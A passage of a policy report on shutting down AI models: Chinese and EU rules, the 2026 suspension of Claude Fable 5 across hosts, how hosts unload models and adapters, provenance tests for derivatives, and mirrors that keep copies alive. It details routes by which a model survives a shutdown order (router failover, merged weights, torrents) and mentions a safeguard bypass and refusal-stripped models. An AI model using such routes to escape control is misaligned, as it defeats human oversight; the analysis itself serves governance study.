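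The measures don't define "promptly" in hours, and the duty begins when the provider discovers the problem. They don't require the provider to build a shutdown switch for the whole model, and another article requires it to keep the service secure, stable and continuous. Article 14 resembles the takedown duties that many countries impose for online content, but the content that China bans includes political speech that would be lawful in Europe or the United States. Article 14 was not written for an AI agent that escapes its operator's control, although a provider could use the same tools to stop one.

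A host could have difficulty meeting the requirement to correct the model. An inference provider running an open-weight model could at least fine-tune its own copy. A company that resold access to a closed model could block certain requests and answers, but only the developer could retrain the model.

If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, Chinese regulators can order it to suspend the service. The order goes directly to the company offering the service. For services offered from abroad, the Cyberspace Administration can ask other agencies to take technical measures, which in practice could mean blocking access.

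China has since developed a lighter procedure for companies that use other people's models. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must go through a security assessment and file details with the authorities, but a company whose application directly calls an already filed model can instead register with a local office. The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, and 105 applications registered that year. Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 also apply to service providers, but they deal with identifying AI-generated content and create no shutdown duty.

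In April 2025 the regulator began a campaign against misuse of AI, whose targets included AI services offered to the public without filing or registration. By June it claimed to have dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. That total doesn't show how many ran on another company's model, or how many were shut down because of something the model had done. The campaign is evidence that Chinese officials act against companies offering AI services, but only weak evidence about how they treat hosts.

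### The same host under both systems

Suppose criminals use the publisher's model, through the inference provider's API, to write software for attacking banks. If the API is a public service in China, the inference provider must act against the criminals' accounts once it discovers what they are doing, and report them. If it refuses, officials can order it to suspend the service, and they don't need to involve the publisher.

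Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission could ask the publisher to withdraw the model, and the publisher could take down its files, but the article would not bar the inference provider from continuing to serve its copy. China's rules cover the inference provider because they apply to whoever offers the service, while the EU's recall power applies to the company that first put the model on the market. However, a Chinese order would stop only that inference provider's service.

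## What a host can switch off

On the evening of June 12, 2026, several American companies stopped serving Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released three days earlier, although the government had sent its order only to Anthropic, the developer. The suspension is a rare public record of what hosts do when asked to stop serving a particular model.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic offered the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards against misuse, while a small number of organisations could use Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards. Amazon sold access to Fable 5 through Bedrock, a service from its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that runs models from several developers.

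Amazon also helped bring about the suspension. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Amazon called administration officials on the night of June 11 to share a way to get past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 p.m., AWS posted a notice, which appears in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. By 9:59 p.m., requests for either model returned an error message directing users to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to AI Central's *Grounded*.

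Other resellers also stopped offering the model. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 the same day in every version of Copilot, its coding assistant. Vercel cut off the model for all users of its router (*Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*). Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic later promised to re-enable the model on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which implies that all three had stopped serving it.

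The order lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the whole order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services and to Vercel's router on July 1. Evidently nobody had deleted its weights, since Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, described it as the same model with stronger safety classifiers, the separate filters that block risky requests.

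The platforms' cooperation shows that a developer can have a closed model stopped on other companies' machines within hours. It is weak evidence about open-weight models, which no single company controls.

### The legal basis of the order

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American products away from military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

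Both were a strained fit. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national. The department had also never before treated access to a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access, which Mayer Brown sees as a sign that the department doesn't yet have that power.

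*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains why it is difficult to treat access to a model as an export. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the technology is "released" to that person. Users of Fable 5 see its answers but never its weights or code. The government could reply that people can use a model's answers to train an imitation, so access gives away some of the technology. But people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from finished software, and the rules don't treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

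An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never decide the question.

The answer matters to hosts because they also sell remote access. Mayer Brown warns that if the department's theory holds, the department could treat any company with an AI cloud product the same way, especially one that finds software flaws. Officials might then be able to send a host a similar letter without a new shutdown law, at least where foreigners use the service.

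### Carrying out an order

Suppose a later rule extended the AI Kill Switch Act to the hypothetical inference provider, and the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it to stop serving the publisher's open-weight model.

The provider would first have to match the name in the order to the copies on its machines. For a model in its own catalogue, this mostly means looking it up, but one model can have several names. In June the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check model names, aliases and routing rules for anything that still pointed to the suspended models (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). An order that named only Fable 5 might have left the same underlying model running as Mythos 5. Customers' own versions are harder to match, particularly if someone has renamed or altered them.

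Hosts routinely stop accepting requests for old models when they retire them. In a notice of July 31, GitHub (2026) listed six models that it would remove from Copilot on September 1, with a suggested replacement for each. It kept one of them for individual subscribers on annual plans, so a host can evidently withdraw a model from some customers and not others. Copilot's users had a month to prepare, whereas an emergency shutdown would come without warning. Hosts can also change the deadlines they set themselves, as Google Cloud did when it postponed an image model's retirement from October 2026 to March 2027 (*Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026).

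Next, the provider would have to end the jobs already running. When it retires a model routinely, it can let them finish, since most answers take seconds. But a customer might have queued 100,000 documents for the model to summarise overnight, and under a shutdown order the provider would have to cancel that queue. An agent is easier to cut off in one respect, because it calls the model again for each new step and loses access as soon as the provider refuses its next request.

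The provider would then unload the weights from its chips. At two bytes for each of the model's 250 billion parameters, one copy needs 500 gigabytes, so the provider might spread each copy over a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Forty copies would occupy 320 chips. Hosts load and unload models as demand changes, so this step is also routine. Customers should already have lost access by this stage, but unloading the model guards against a forgotten route that still accepts requests.

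Hosts are less used to blocking redeployment. Their software often restarts a model that has crashed and adds copies when demand rises, so it might treat the shutdown as a fault and load the model again. The host would have to change the settings that cause this and stop staff and customers from launching the model from a stored file. People are rarely determined to bring back a model that has been routinely retired, so many hosts have probably never tested whether they could prevent it.

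The House bill would also require the provider to preserve the weights and activity records. Keeping one 500-gigabyte file is easy, but the provider would need to restrict access to it, as OpenAI did with its research model in July. It would also have to stop automatically deleting the records. Anthropic kept Fable 5's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, according to GitHub. Without a hold, records from the model's launch on June 9 would have been deleted by July 9, so an investigation that began a month after the incident would have found no records of it.

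Finally, the provider would have to confirm that the model was off, which is harder than it sounds. The Japanese technology company Classmethod tested Bedrock on the day Fable 5 came back and published the results in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The catalogue listed the model as active in five regions, but while one way of reaching it worked, another failed on all three attempts from Virginia, and a third returned a message that the model did not exist.

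After a shutdown, a model could be gone from the provider's catalogue but still reachable by one route. The provider would therefore need to send a test request by every route and record when each one stopped working. Government inspectors could repeat those tests from outside, but they would need access to the provider's systems to look for copies that only its staff could use.

### Four hosting arrangements

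How well this procedure works depends on what the host controls:

| Arrangement | Can the host find the model by name? | What can the host stop? | Who else might lose service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared public endpoint | Yes | The model, or one customer's access | Everyone who uses the model |
| Many adapters on one base model | Yes for the base, less reliably for an adapter | One adapter, or the base | Every adapter's customer, if the base stops |
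| Dedicated service with uploaded weights | Only if the customer has described them accurately | That customer's service | The customer's own users |
| Rented processors | No | The machines, or the customer's account | Anyone relying on the customer's other work |

A shared public endpoint is an internet address where all customers send requests to the same pool of copies of a model. The host can stop the model for everyone with one set of changes, without the developer's help. For example, Google Cloud offers a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a fully managed service, so Google could presumably withdraw it without asking DeepSeek.

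### Adapters and the base model

Many customised models are not separate models in the host's memory. The host loads one base model and adds a small adapter for each customer. A common method, low-rank adaptation, deals with the large tables of numbers, or matrices, that make up a model's weights. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. Low-rank adaptation leaves W as it is and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A. The customised matrix is then:

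W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, so the two will add together, but the host only has to store B and A:

(4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072 numbers

That is about 0.8% of the original matrix, so the host could store 128 such adapters in the space of one more copy of W. This is why it can serve so many customised versions.

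The host can apply each customer's adapter as requests arrive, without computing W' in advance. When a request reaches this part of the model as a list of numbers, x, the chips calculate Wx with the shared matrix and then add BAx with that customer's adapter. Because the adapter only corrects the base model's result, every customer's version stops working if the host unloads the base. The host can also remove one customer's B and A without affecting the base or the other adapters.

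The small host might serve 300 adapters on the publisher's model. One belongs to the medical software company that reads X-rays, and another to a customer who has trained the model not to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. The host could remove the second customer's adapter and leave the other 299 running. It should also block that customer's account so that the customer can't upload the adapter again. But if the government ordered the host to stop the publisher's model, all 300 adapters would stop working, including the one used to read X-rays.

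The narrower order is better when the adapter causes the problem. It would not be enough if the base model caused it, because the other 299 versions might have the same problem.

Merged models are an exception. Somebody can add the adapter's update BA to the base weights W once and save the result as a complete new set of weights. The merged model does not need the separate base, so unloading the base would not stop it, and the host would not find it in a list of adapters. An order that covered derivatives would require the host to look for merged models separately.

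### Uploaded weights and rented processors

In a dedicated service, the customer uploads its own weights and the host runs them on machines set aside for that customer. The host knows which customer and which file are involved, so it can shut the service down without affecting other customers. It is harder for the host to know what the file contains. The file may come with a description of the model, but the customer wrote it and it could be inaccurate.

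The customer may also have permission to restart the service or delete the file. The host would have to remove both permissions before telling the customer about the order. Otherwise the customer could switch the model back on or destroy the evidence.

Heim and colleagues found that a company that rents out processors usually can't tell which customer is running a particular model. Once somebody else identified the customer, the provider could disconnect the machines from the internet, switch them off or close the account.

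Evidence is hard to preserve here because switching off a machine clears the weights from its chips' memory. A copy may remain on disk, but the provider can't read it if the customer has encrypted it and holds the key. The provider would also have no record of prompts and answers, since they never passed through its own services. It could confirm only that certain machines were off.

A host could avoid this by first disconnecting the machines from the network and leaving them running until investigators arrived. Outside users would lose access to the model, but it could keep running on those machines.

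### What a host doesn't know

Even a host with full control of the model may not know what its customers are doing with it. An agent usually runs on somebody else's computer, so the host sees only the text that passes to and from the model. It might see the model output a command for breaking into a server, but it can't see whose server it is or whether the owner has agreed. Security testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, send much the same requests as criminals. An order to stop "the agent that attacked the bank" would be hard for the host to follow unless it identified an account.

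Some hosts have promised not to keep the records that would help. According to GitHub, Copilot's other Claude models operate under "zero data retention". Virtualization Review's *As Fable, Mythos Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) describes a similar option for Claude on Microsoft's platform, under which Anthropic doesn't keep prompts and answers after a request is complete. Customers with confidential data have good reasons to want this. But an order to preserve records can't recover records that nobody kept. At most, a host could start recording after the order arrived, when the model should already be off.

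Anthropic made an exception for Fable 5 because its safety classifiers needed stored data to detect abuse. GitHub left the model off by default for Copilot's business customers, who had to accept the data storage before they could use it. The same compromise could work in a shutdown rule that required record-keeping only for the most capable models. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't impose that condition as easily, because a host can run its own copy without the developer's classifiers.

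Hosts also find it hard to judge how serious an incident is. Amazon had researchers who could find a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but most hosts presumably have no such researchers. Even in Amazon's case, Anthropic disagreed about the danger after seeing a demonstration, because the technique had uncovered only a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic later proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating such bypasses, according to Financial Express.

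If Amazon and Anthropic could disagree about a model they both knew well, a small host could hardly decide on its own whether to stop a model. That is a reason for someone else to make the decision, but the host still needs to be able to carry it out.

### When a router finds another host

An order to one host may not stop the activity, because routers exist partly to keep services running when a host fails. Suppose a router sends 60% of requests for the publisher's model to the inference provider, 25% to a second host and 15% to a third. The government orders the inference provider to stop, and the provider starts returning errors. The router responds as it would to any other outage, by sending the requests to the other two hosts, which now receive about 62% and 38% of the traffic.

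If those hosts have enough spare chips, users, including the criminals whose activity led to the order, may notice only a slight delay. The inference provider can truthfully confirm that it did everything the order required, even though those criminals are still using the same model.

This didn't happen with Fable 5 because the known resellers stopped too, and Vercel removed the model from its router. A router can also remove an open-weight model, but customers could still open accounts directly with the remaining hosts. To take the model off the market, the government would have to order every host to stop at about the same time. Cutting off only the criminals would be easier. The router could block their account, and the hosts could warn one another about them if the law let them share that information.

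A router can also switch to a different model. When Fable 5 returned, its new classifiers sometimes blocked ordinary coding requests, and Zheng advised customers to set up "model fallbacks" so that another model would answer instead. This helps programmers keep working, but it could undermine a shutdown if the replacement model has the same dangerous ability.

Anthropic claimed that this was true in June. According to Financial Express, its tests showed that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger of its product. But if it was right, customers who followed the advice in the error message and moved to Opus 4.8 still had access to the ability that had alarmed the government.

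## How to find the copies and derivatives of a model

Customers rename and alter models, so a host ordered to stop running an open-weight model can't rely on names to decide which of its files the order covers. Officials also need to know which companies are running the model, and even those companies' customers may not know.

### Identical copies

The simplest test uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. Under the common SHA-256 standard, the code has 64 characters for a file of any size, and two different files will practically never produce the same one. An order could include the hash of the publisher's weights, and a host could compare it with the hashes of the files it stores. A program that reads a gigabyte per second would need about eight minutes to hash a 500-gigabyte model.

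Hashes can identify only exact copies of a model. Changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different hash, and fine-tuning can change billions of numbers. Compressing the publisher's model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink it from 500 gigabytes to 125 and leave its behavior much the same, but its hash would change. Merging combines the weights of several models, so the hash of the result matches none of them. Adapters are less of a problem, because a host that finds and stops the base model also stops the adapters that run on it.

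An order that covers derivatives therefore needs some way to establish that one model descends from another.

### What repository records show

The easiest way to find a model's derivatives is to check which model their makers say they started from. Hugging Face's hub lets people tag a model with the name of the model they made it from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these tags in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the hub. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had descendants of their own. With such tags, an official could list a model's declared derivatives in minutes.

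Most models have no record of being fine-tuned from another model. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, or about one for every ten models. The other models include originals and models with a different kind of link, such as compression, so nobody knows how many derivatives are unrecorded. Counts of links also vary widely. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) gives 3.02 million links of all kinds for a July 2025 snapshot, which is more than one per model, although the snapshot has about as many models as Laufer and colleagues studied. Officials would need to know what a database counts as a link before relying on it.

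Derivatives also tend to have less documentation than their parents. About 67% of the models Laufer and colleagues studied had a model card, the page that describes a model and its uses. A derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30% of derivatives had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". In 15% of the 320,065 parent-child pairs with recorded licences, the child had a different licence from its parent. When the licences differed, the child's was usually less restrictive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. People who ignore a licence may also ignore a legal duty to declare where a model came from.

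People can trace the ancestry of a small number of models by hand. *Model Maps* (2026) uses published technical reports to do this for 15 model families from 13 organisations. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), four people examined models on Hugging Face and sometimes had to search publications and code to learn whether one model came from another. That study also found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. A missing record at any step could hide the connection. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) argues that researchers should infer models' ancestry from their weights, because most public models lack documentation.

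### Comparing weights

A model's weights begin as random numbers, which training adjusts. Two developers who train separately start from different numbers, so their finished weights shouldn't be close, even if they used the same data. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's finished weights and usually stays close to them. An investigator can measure the distance between two sets of weights, but still has to decide how small a distance is suspicious.

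*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models are related. The test makes many scrambled versions of one model, each of which would be just as likely as the real one if the two models were unrelated. It then measures how closely the real model and each scrambled version match the other model. If the two models were unrelated, the real one would match better than all of 999 scrambled versions only once in 1,000 times.

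The researchers tried several versions of the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

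Whoever runs the test chooses its false-positive rate. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, it will wrongly link about one in 1,000 unrelated pairs, as long as the models meet its assumptions about architecture and training. Those assumptions can fail if somebody has disguised a model's origin. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for such cases, and it also works on models with different architectures. It has no mathematical guarantee, but it gave a clear signal for every related pair they tried and behaved as it should on 141 unrelated pairs. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

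Both tests require the weights of both models. An inference provider can get both sets, because the hosted model's files are on its machines and the publisher's are public. An investigator who can only send requests to a service can't use either test.

The tests also show only that two models are related, not which came first. Suppose an order named a dangerous version of the publisher's model that one customer had fine-tuned. The tests would flag that version's descendants, but also the publisher's original and every other model fine-tuned from it, including the one that reads X-rays. The host would need dates or other records to tell the named model's descendants from its other relatives.

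### Comparing answers

An investigator without the weights can compare a suspect model's answers with those of its possible parents. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent the same short random prompts to the suspect and the possible parents, and counted how often they produced the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the researchers also compared the suspect with control models that other developers had trained independently.

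Suppose the suspect model matches the publisher's model on 1,650 of 3,000 prompts (55%) and the closest control model on 1,200 (40%). A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, so the suspect model is probably a derivative. If it matched the publisher's model on only 1,230 prompts (41%), chance could easily explain the difference.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections totaling more than 600 models. Using 3,000 prompts per model, they identified 89% of the derivatives in one collection and 82% in the other, and 90% to 95% of their positive results were correct. When the investigator already suspected a particular parent, as officials would if an order named the publisher's model, nearly all the positive results were correct.

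Using more prompts found more derivatives but also produced more false matches, because the test began to pick up weaker similarities between unrelated models. For example, medical models that two companies develop independently may give similar answers because they do similar work. The choice of control models matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls in the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the positive results were correct.

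The results may not carry over to the largest models, because none of the models tested had more than 4 billion parameters, while the publisher's has 250 billion. Nikolić and colleagues also did not test the method against people who understand it and try to evade it, and they expect heavy retraining to hide some derivatives. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports tests of a newer method on relatives of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, including merged models and models made with adapters. These models also came from Hugging Face and had identifiable parents. Researchers can measure accuracy only on models whose ancestry they know, and a model whose maker has hidden its origin may be harder to trace.

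Another difficulty is that most of the models in Nikolić and colleagues' collections were derivatives, including 383 of the 531 in the larger one. But derivatives of any one model would be rare in a whole repository, so even an accurate test would produce mostly false alarms there.

### Searching a whole repository

Suppose officials search a repository of 3 million models, 5,000 of which are derivatives of the publisher's model. The test detects 95% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of all other models.

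The test will flag 4,750 derivatives and miss 250. But it will also flag 1% of the other 2,995,000 models, which is 29,950. Only 4,750 of the 34,700 flagged models, or about 14%, are derivatives. If hosts stopped every flagged model, they would shut down about six unrelated models for every derivative.

Human reviewers could remove many of the mistakes, but at two hours per model, checking the whole list would take 69,400 hours, or about a year's work for 35 people. During an emergency, officials would have to choose between waiting for the review and shutting down the listed models, most of which are unrelated to the original.

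A second test would help more. If the first compared answers, officials could recheck the flagged models by comparing weights, which the repository would have. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the second test would leave only about 30 of the 29,950 wrong flags. This assumes the two tests make different mistakes, which is plausible because similar training data can mislead a comparison of answers but does not affect the false-positive rate of Zhu and colleagues' main test.

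Officials could also search fewer models. Many models in a repository are only files, and nobody is selling access to them. Laufer and colleagues found that just 5.96% of models on Hugging Face were ready to run through its own service or API, without the user having to host them. The same share of 3 million would be about 180,000. Suppose 2,000 of those are derivatives of the publisher's model, and that officials can narrow the search again to 20,000 models with the same architecture:

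| Models searched | Derivatives among them | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 million | 5,000 | 4,750 | 29,950 | 14% |
| 180,000 ready to run | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,780 | 52% |
| 20,000 with the same architecture | 2,000 | 1,900 | 180 | 91% |

The narrower searches leave out 3,000 derivatives that anyone could still download and run. The last row may also be too optimistic, because models with the same architecture might resemble one another more than models in general, and the test could then wrongly flag more than 1% of them. Still, narrowing the search raises the share of correct flags far more than modestly improving the test does. If the test detected every derivative among the 3 million models but still wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, that share would rise only from 13.7% to 14.3%.

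A wrong flag does less harm if it leads to a question rather than a shutdown. A host could ask the customer where the model came from, compare the weights, and suspend the model only if the comparison contradicted the customer's answer. That would work for most customers, but it would also warn a criminal that the host was investigating.

### Derivatives, distillation and new models

Even a perfect test can't determine how much a model has to change before it stops being a derivative. California's vetoed bill and the European Commission's guidelines both set that threshold mainly by the computing power used to modify the model. This is a poor guide to what a host should switch off, because even a modification that uses a lot of computing power may leave the original's dangerous abilities intact.

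It would make more sense for a shutdown order to define a derivative by where its weights came from. The definition could include any model made by fine-tuning, compressing, pruning or merging the named model, regardless of cost. A host could then check its files by comparing weights, and customers could not escape an order by spending more on training.

But this definition covers some models that pose little danger. A merged model might take only a small part of its weights from the publisher's model, and Llemma was a specialist in mathematics after its 750 billion extra tokens. An order could therefore require hosts to check every model descended from the original, but not to stop them all. If the danger came from the original model, hosts might suspend every derivative at first and restore each one when its owner showed that it no longer had the problem.

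Distilled models are harder to identify. A developer distils a model by training another one to imitate its answers. The new model may learn much of what the original can do, including dangerous abilities, but its weights can start from random numbers. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat such a model as independent, and their tests are not meant to detect the connection. Comparing the two models' answers might show a resemblance, but it would be hard to tell whether it came from distillation or from training on similar data.

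A definition of derivatives that included distilled models could also cover much of the industry. According to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026), Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities on an industrial scale to improve their own models. If the accusation is true, an order to stop one version of Claude might, under that definition, extend to those companies' open-weight models and to everything fine-tuned from them. Hosts would be unable to judge whether the accusation was true.

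It would be more practical to treat a distilled model as a new model and let officials name it in a separate order if they found it had the same dangerous ability. This would be slower, and people could keep using the distilled model in the meantime. But officials could base the order on tests of what the model can do, and would not need its training history, which the developer may have kept secret.

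### Which company is running the model

A complete list of derivatives would still not show which companies were running them. A customer knows which company sends the bill, but that company may pass requests to another, which may pass them on again.

Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos, led by HD Moore, studied where such requests end up. They sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and fake keys to Amazon cloud accounts. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, Moore sent each address or key in only one request to one provider. If anybody later opened an address or tried a key, the researchers knew which request had leaked.

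Some requests travelled much further than customers would have expected. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that providers based in the United States passed prompts to Chinese AI organisations, and that one planted link turned up in a company's internal chat in China. UA.News adds that systems at one Chinese laboratory opened the planted links in more than half of the requests sent to its models from July to October. The same thing happened with requests sent through some American hosts that were reselling the laboratory's models. A customer might have chosen an American host specifically to keep its data away from the laboratory.

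Dragos also used error messages and image downloads to map about 2,000 routes that requests could take, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. Hundreds of those routes included a system that the researchers couldn't identify. Under30CEO is a small business site, so these figures need some caution. If they are roughly right, even specialists who spent months on the problem often couldn't name every company involved.

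At least three hosting providers showed signs of a break-in, and intruders used stolen keys to send tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's systems. Under30CEO reports that none of the three knew about the problem until Dragos told them. If a government asked a host to confirm where its requests went, the host might therefore give an honest but incorrect answer.

*OpenRouter Boots Three AI Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (Faisal, 2026) says Dragos published its research on November 19. OpenRouter, a router that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account, responded on November 22 with a statement, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It said it had removed three providers and that 125 endpoints could no longer claim zero data retention, some of them only as a precaution. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of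 its own systems. It also began checking network paths for providers that might be forwarding requests to third parties, which suggests that it had not known for certain where all of its requests went.

ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* identifies the three providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita, all of which had published notices about incidents. But OpenRouter had not confirmed any names by December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), and a published notice doesn't prove that a company was one of the three.

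Novita's notice matters most for shutdown orders. ENTER.CO reports that Novita admitted to a routing error that sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax's own service between May 28 and November 11. Some customers who thought they were using a model on Novita's machines were therefore using MiniMax's. If a government had ordered Novita in August to stop running the model, and Novita had only unloaded the weights from its chips, those customers might not have noticed. Novita could have cut off their access by refusing their requests instead of forwarding them. An order to a host therefore needs to cover selling access to a model as well as running it.

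Dragos' method can't produce a full list of hosts, because it misses any host that runs the model without opening the link. An opened link shows that somebody read the prompt, but that reader might be a thief or a company checking for abuse, rather than whoever ran the model.

Some resellers hide the route. The Hacker News describes a service called Poison Claude that sent requests through a pool of cloud accounts its customers couldn't see. Resellers may also substitute a cheaper model for the one they advertise. *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* (2026), a researcher's blog post, reports that 45.83% of the unofficial services in one audit failed a test of the model's identity. That figure doesn't apply to established hosts, but it means an investigator can't rely on the name in a catalogue. Comparing answers could help identify the model, but finding the machine it ran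 on would usually require records from each company along the route.

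## What keeps running after the hosts comply

Suppose the U.S. government orders every host in the country to stop running the publisher's open-weight model and everything derived from it, and the hosts find and shut down all their copies. Private servers and foreign hosts would still be running the model. People could also reload it from their own disks or download it from mirrors, which are sites that keep copies of files from elsewhere. How much this matters depends on how many copies there are and who has the hardware to run them.

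### Counting what remains

Nobody knows how many copies of a popular open-weight model exist. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives a total of 1.7 billion unique downloads for the more than two million models then on Hugging Face. The average is about 850 per model, but a few popular models probably account for most of the total. Download counts can also differ greatly from the number of surviving copies, because one company may download the weights every time it starts a new server and delete them afterwards, while another may download them once and copy them to 1,000 machines.

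People can also inflate download counts. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake version of an OpenAI model that carried data-stealing software. The repository recorded about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though many were probably fake. Hugging Face then disabled it, but anyone who had downloaded the file still had it.

There seems to be no good public figure for the share of open-weight use that passes through commercial hosts. Each host can measure its own traffic, a router can measure only what its customers send, and a company running a model on a private server has no reason to report anything. There is also no reliable count of hosts by country, and Dragos' research suggests that one would be hard to make, since some American hosts were passing requests to China.

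Without those figures, the best anyone can do is work out how much depends on them. Let *h* be the share of a model's use that goes through commercial hosts, *d* the share of that hosted use in the country that issues the order, and *m* the share of cut-off use that moves somewhere else. The share of use that continues is then:

1 − *h* × *d* × (1 − *m*)

If hosts handle 95% of a model's use, American hosts handle 90% of that, and 10% of the cut-off use moves elsewhere, then about 23% of the original use continues. If the three figures are instead 80%, 60% and 50%, about 76% continues. These numbers are invented, but none is absurd, so an order that every American host obeyed might stop most of a model's use or only about a quarter of it.

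The share that moves may be the most important of the three, and it would probably grow with time. Customers could open an account with a foreign host in minutes. Sometimes that host would be the model's developer, as with Z.ai, which sells access to its own GLM-5.3. But foreign hosts would need enough spare chips to serve the new customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so some customers might face high prices or long waits in the first weeks.

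### Mirrors and private archives

Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* reports that, after Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, bloggers urged people to save copies of models in case they disappeared. One recommended storing even models too large for the owner's current computer. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied that the company wasn't going anywhere.

Others are building mirrors with BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers instead of from a central site. Someone who shares the whole file is called a seeder. As long as one seeder remains, other people can make new copies, so a government would have to find every seeder to remove a file completely.

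These mirrors are still small. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises more than 669,000 eligible models, but its trending list shows only seven seeders for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and one for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which takes up 765 gigabytes. *LibreAGI* (2026), an article on a Korean developers' forum, describes a members-only archive that held 33 items at the end of November. All the original repositories the archive pointed to were still on Hugging Face.

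The low numbers may understate how much sharing would follow a shutdown order, because few people bother to share a file that anyone can get from Hugging Face. LibreAGI also gives members four times the usual credit for sharing a model that has only one copy left. Of its 33 items, 23 are models modified so they no longer refuse requests, the kind that officials might most want to remove.

### The memory arithmetic

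A person who has saved a model still needs a machine that can run it, and the main obstacle is usually memory. The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes used to store each one. There are eight bits in a byte, so a 27-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs:

27 billion × 0.5 bytes = 13.5 gigabytes

That fits on one gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. The file sizes on Pirate Face agree with this arithmetic. Qwen3.8-27B is 56 gigabytes, close to the 54 expected at 16 bits per parameter, and one compressed version is 12 gigabytes, or about 3.6 bits per parameter.

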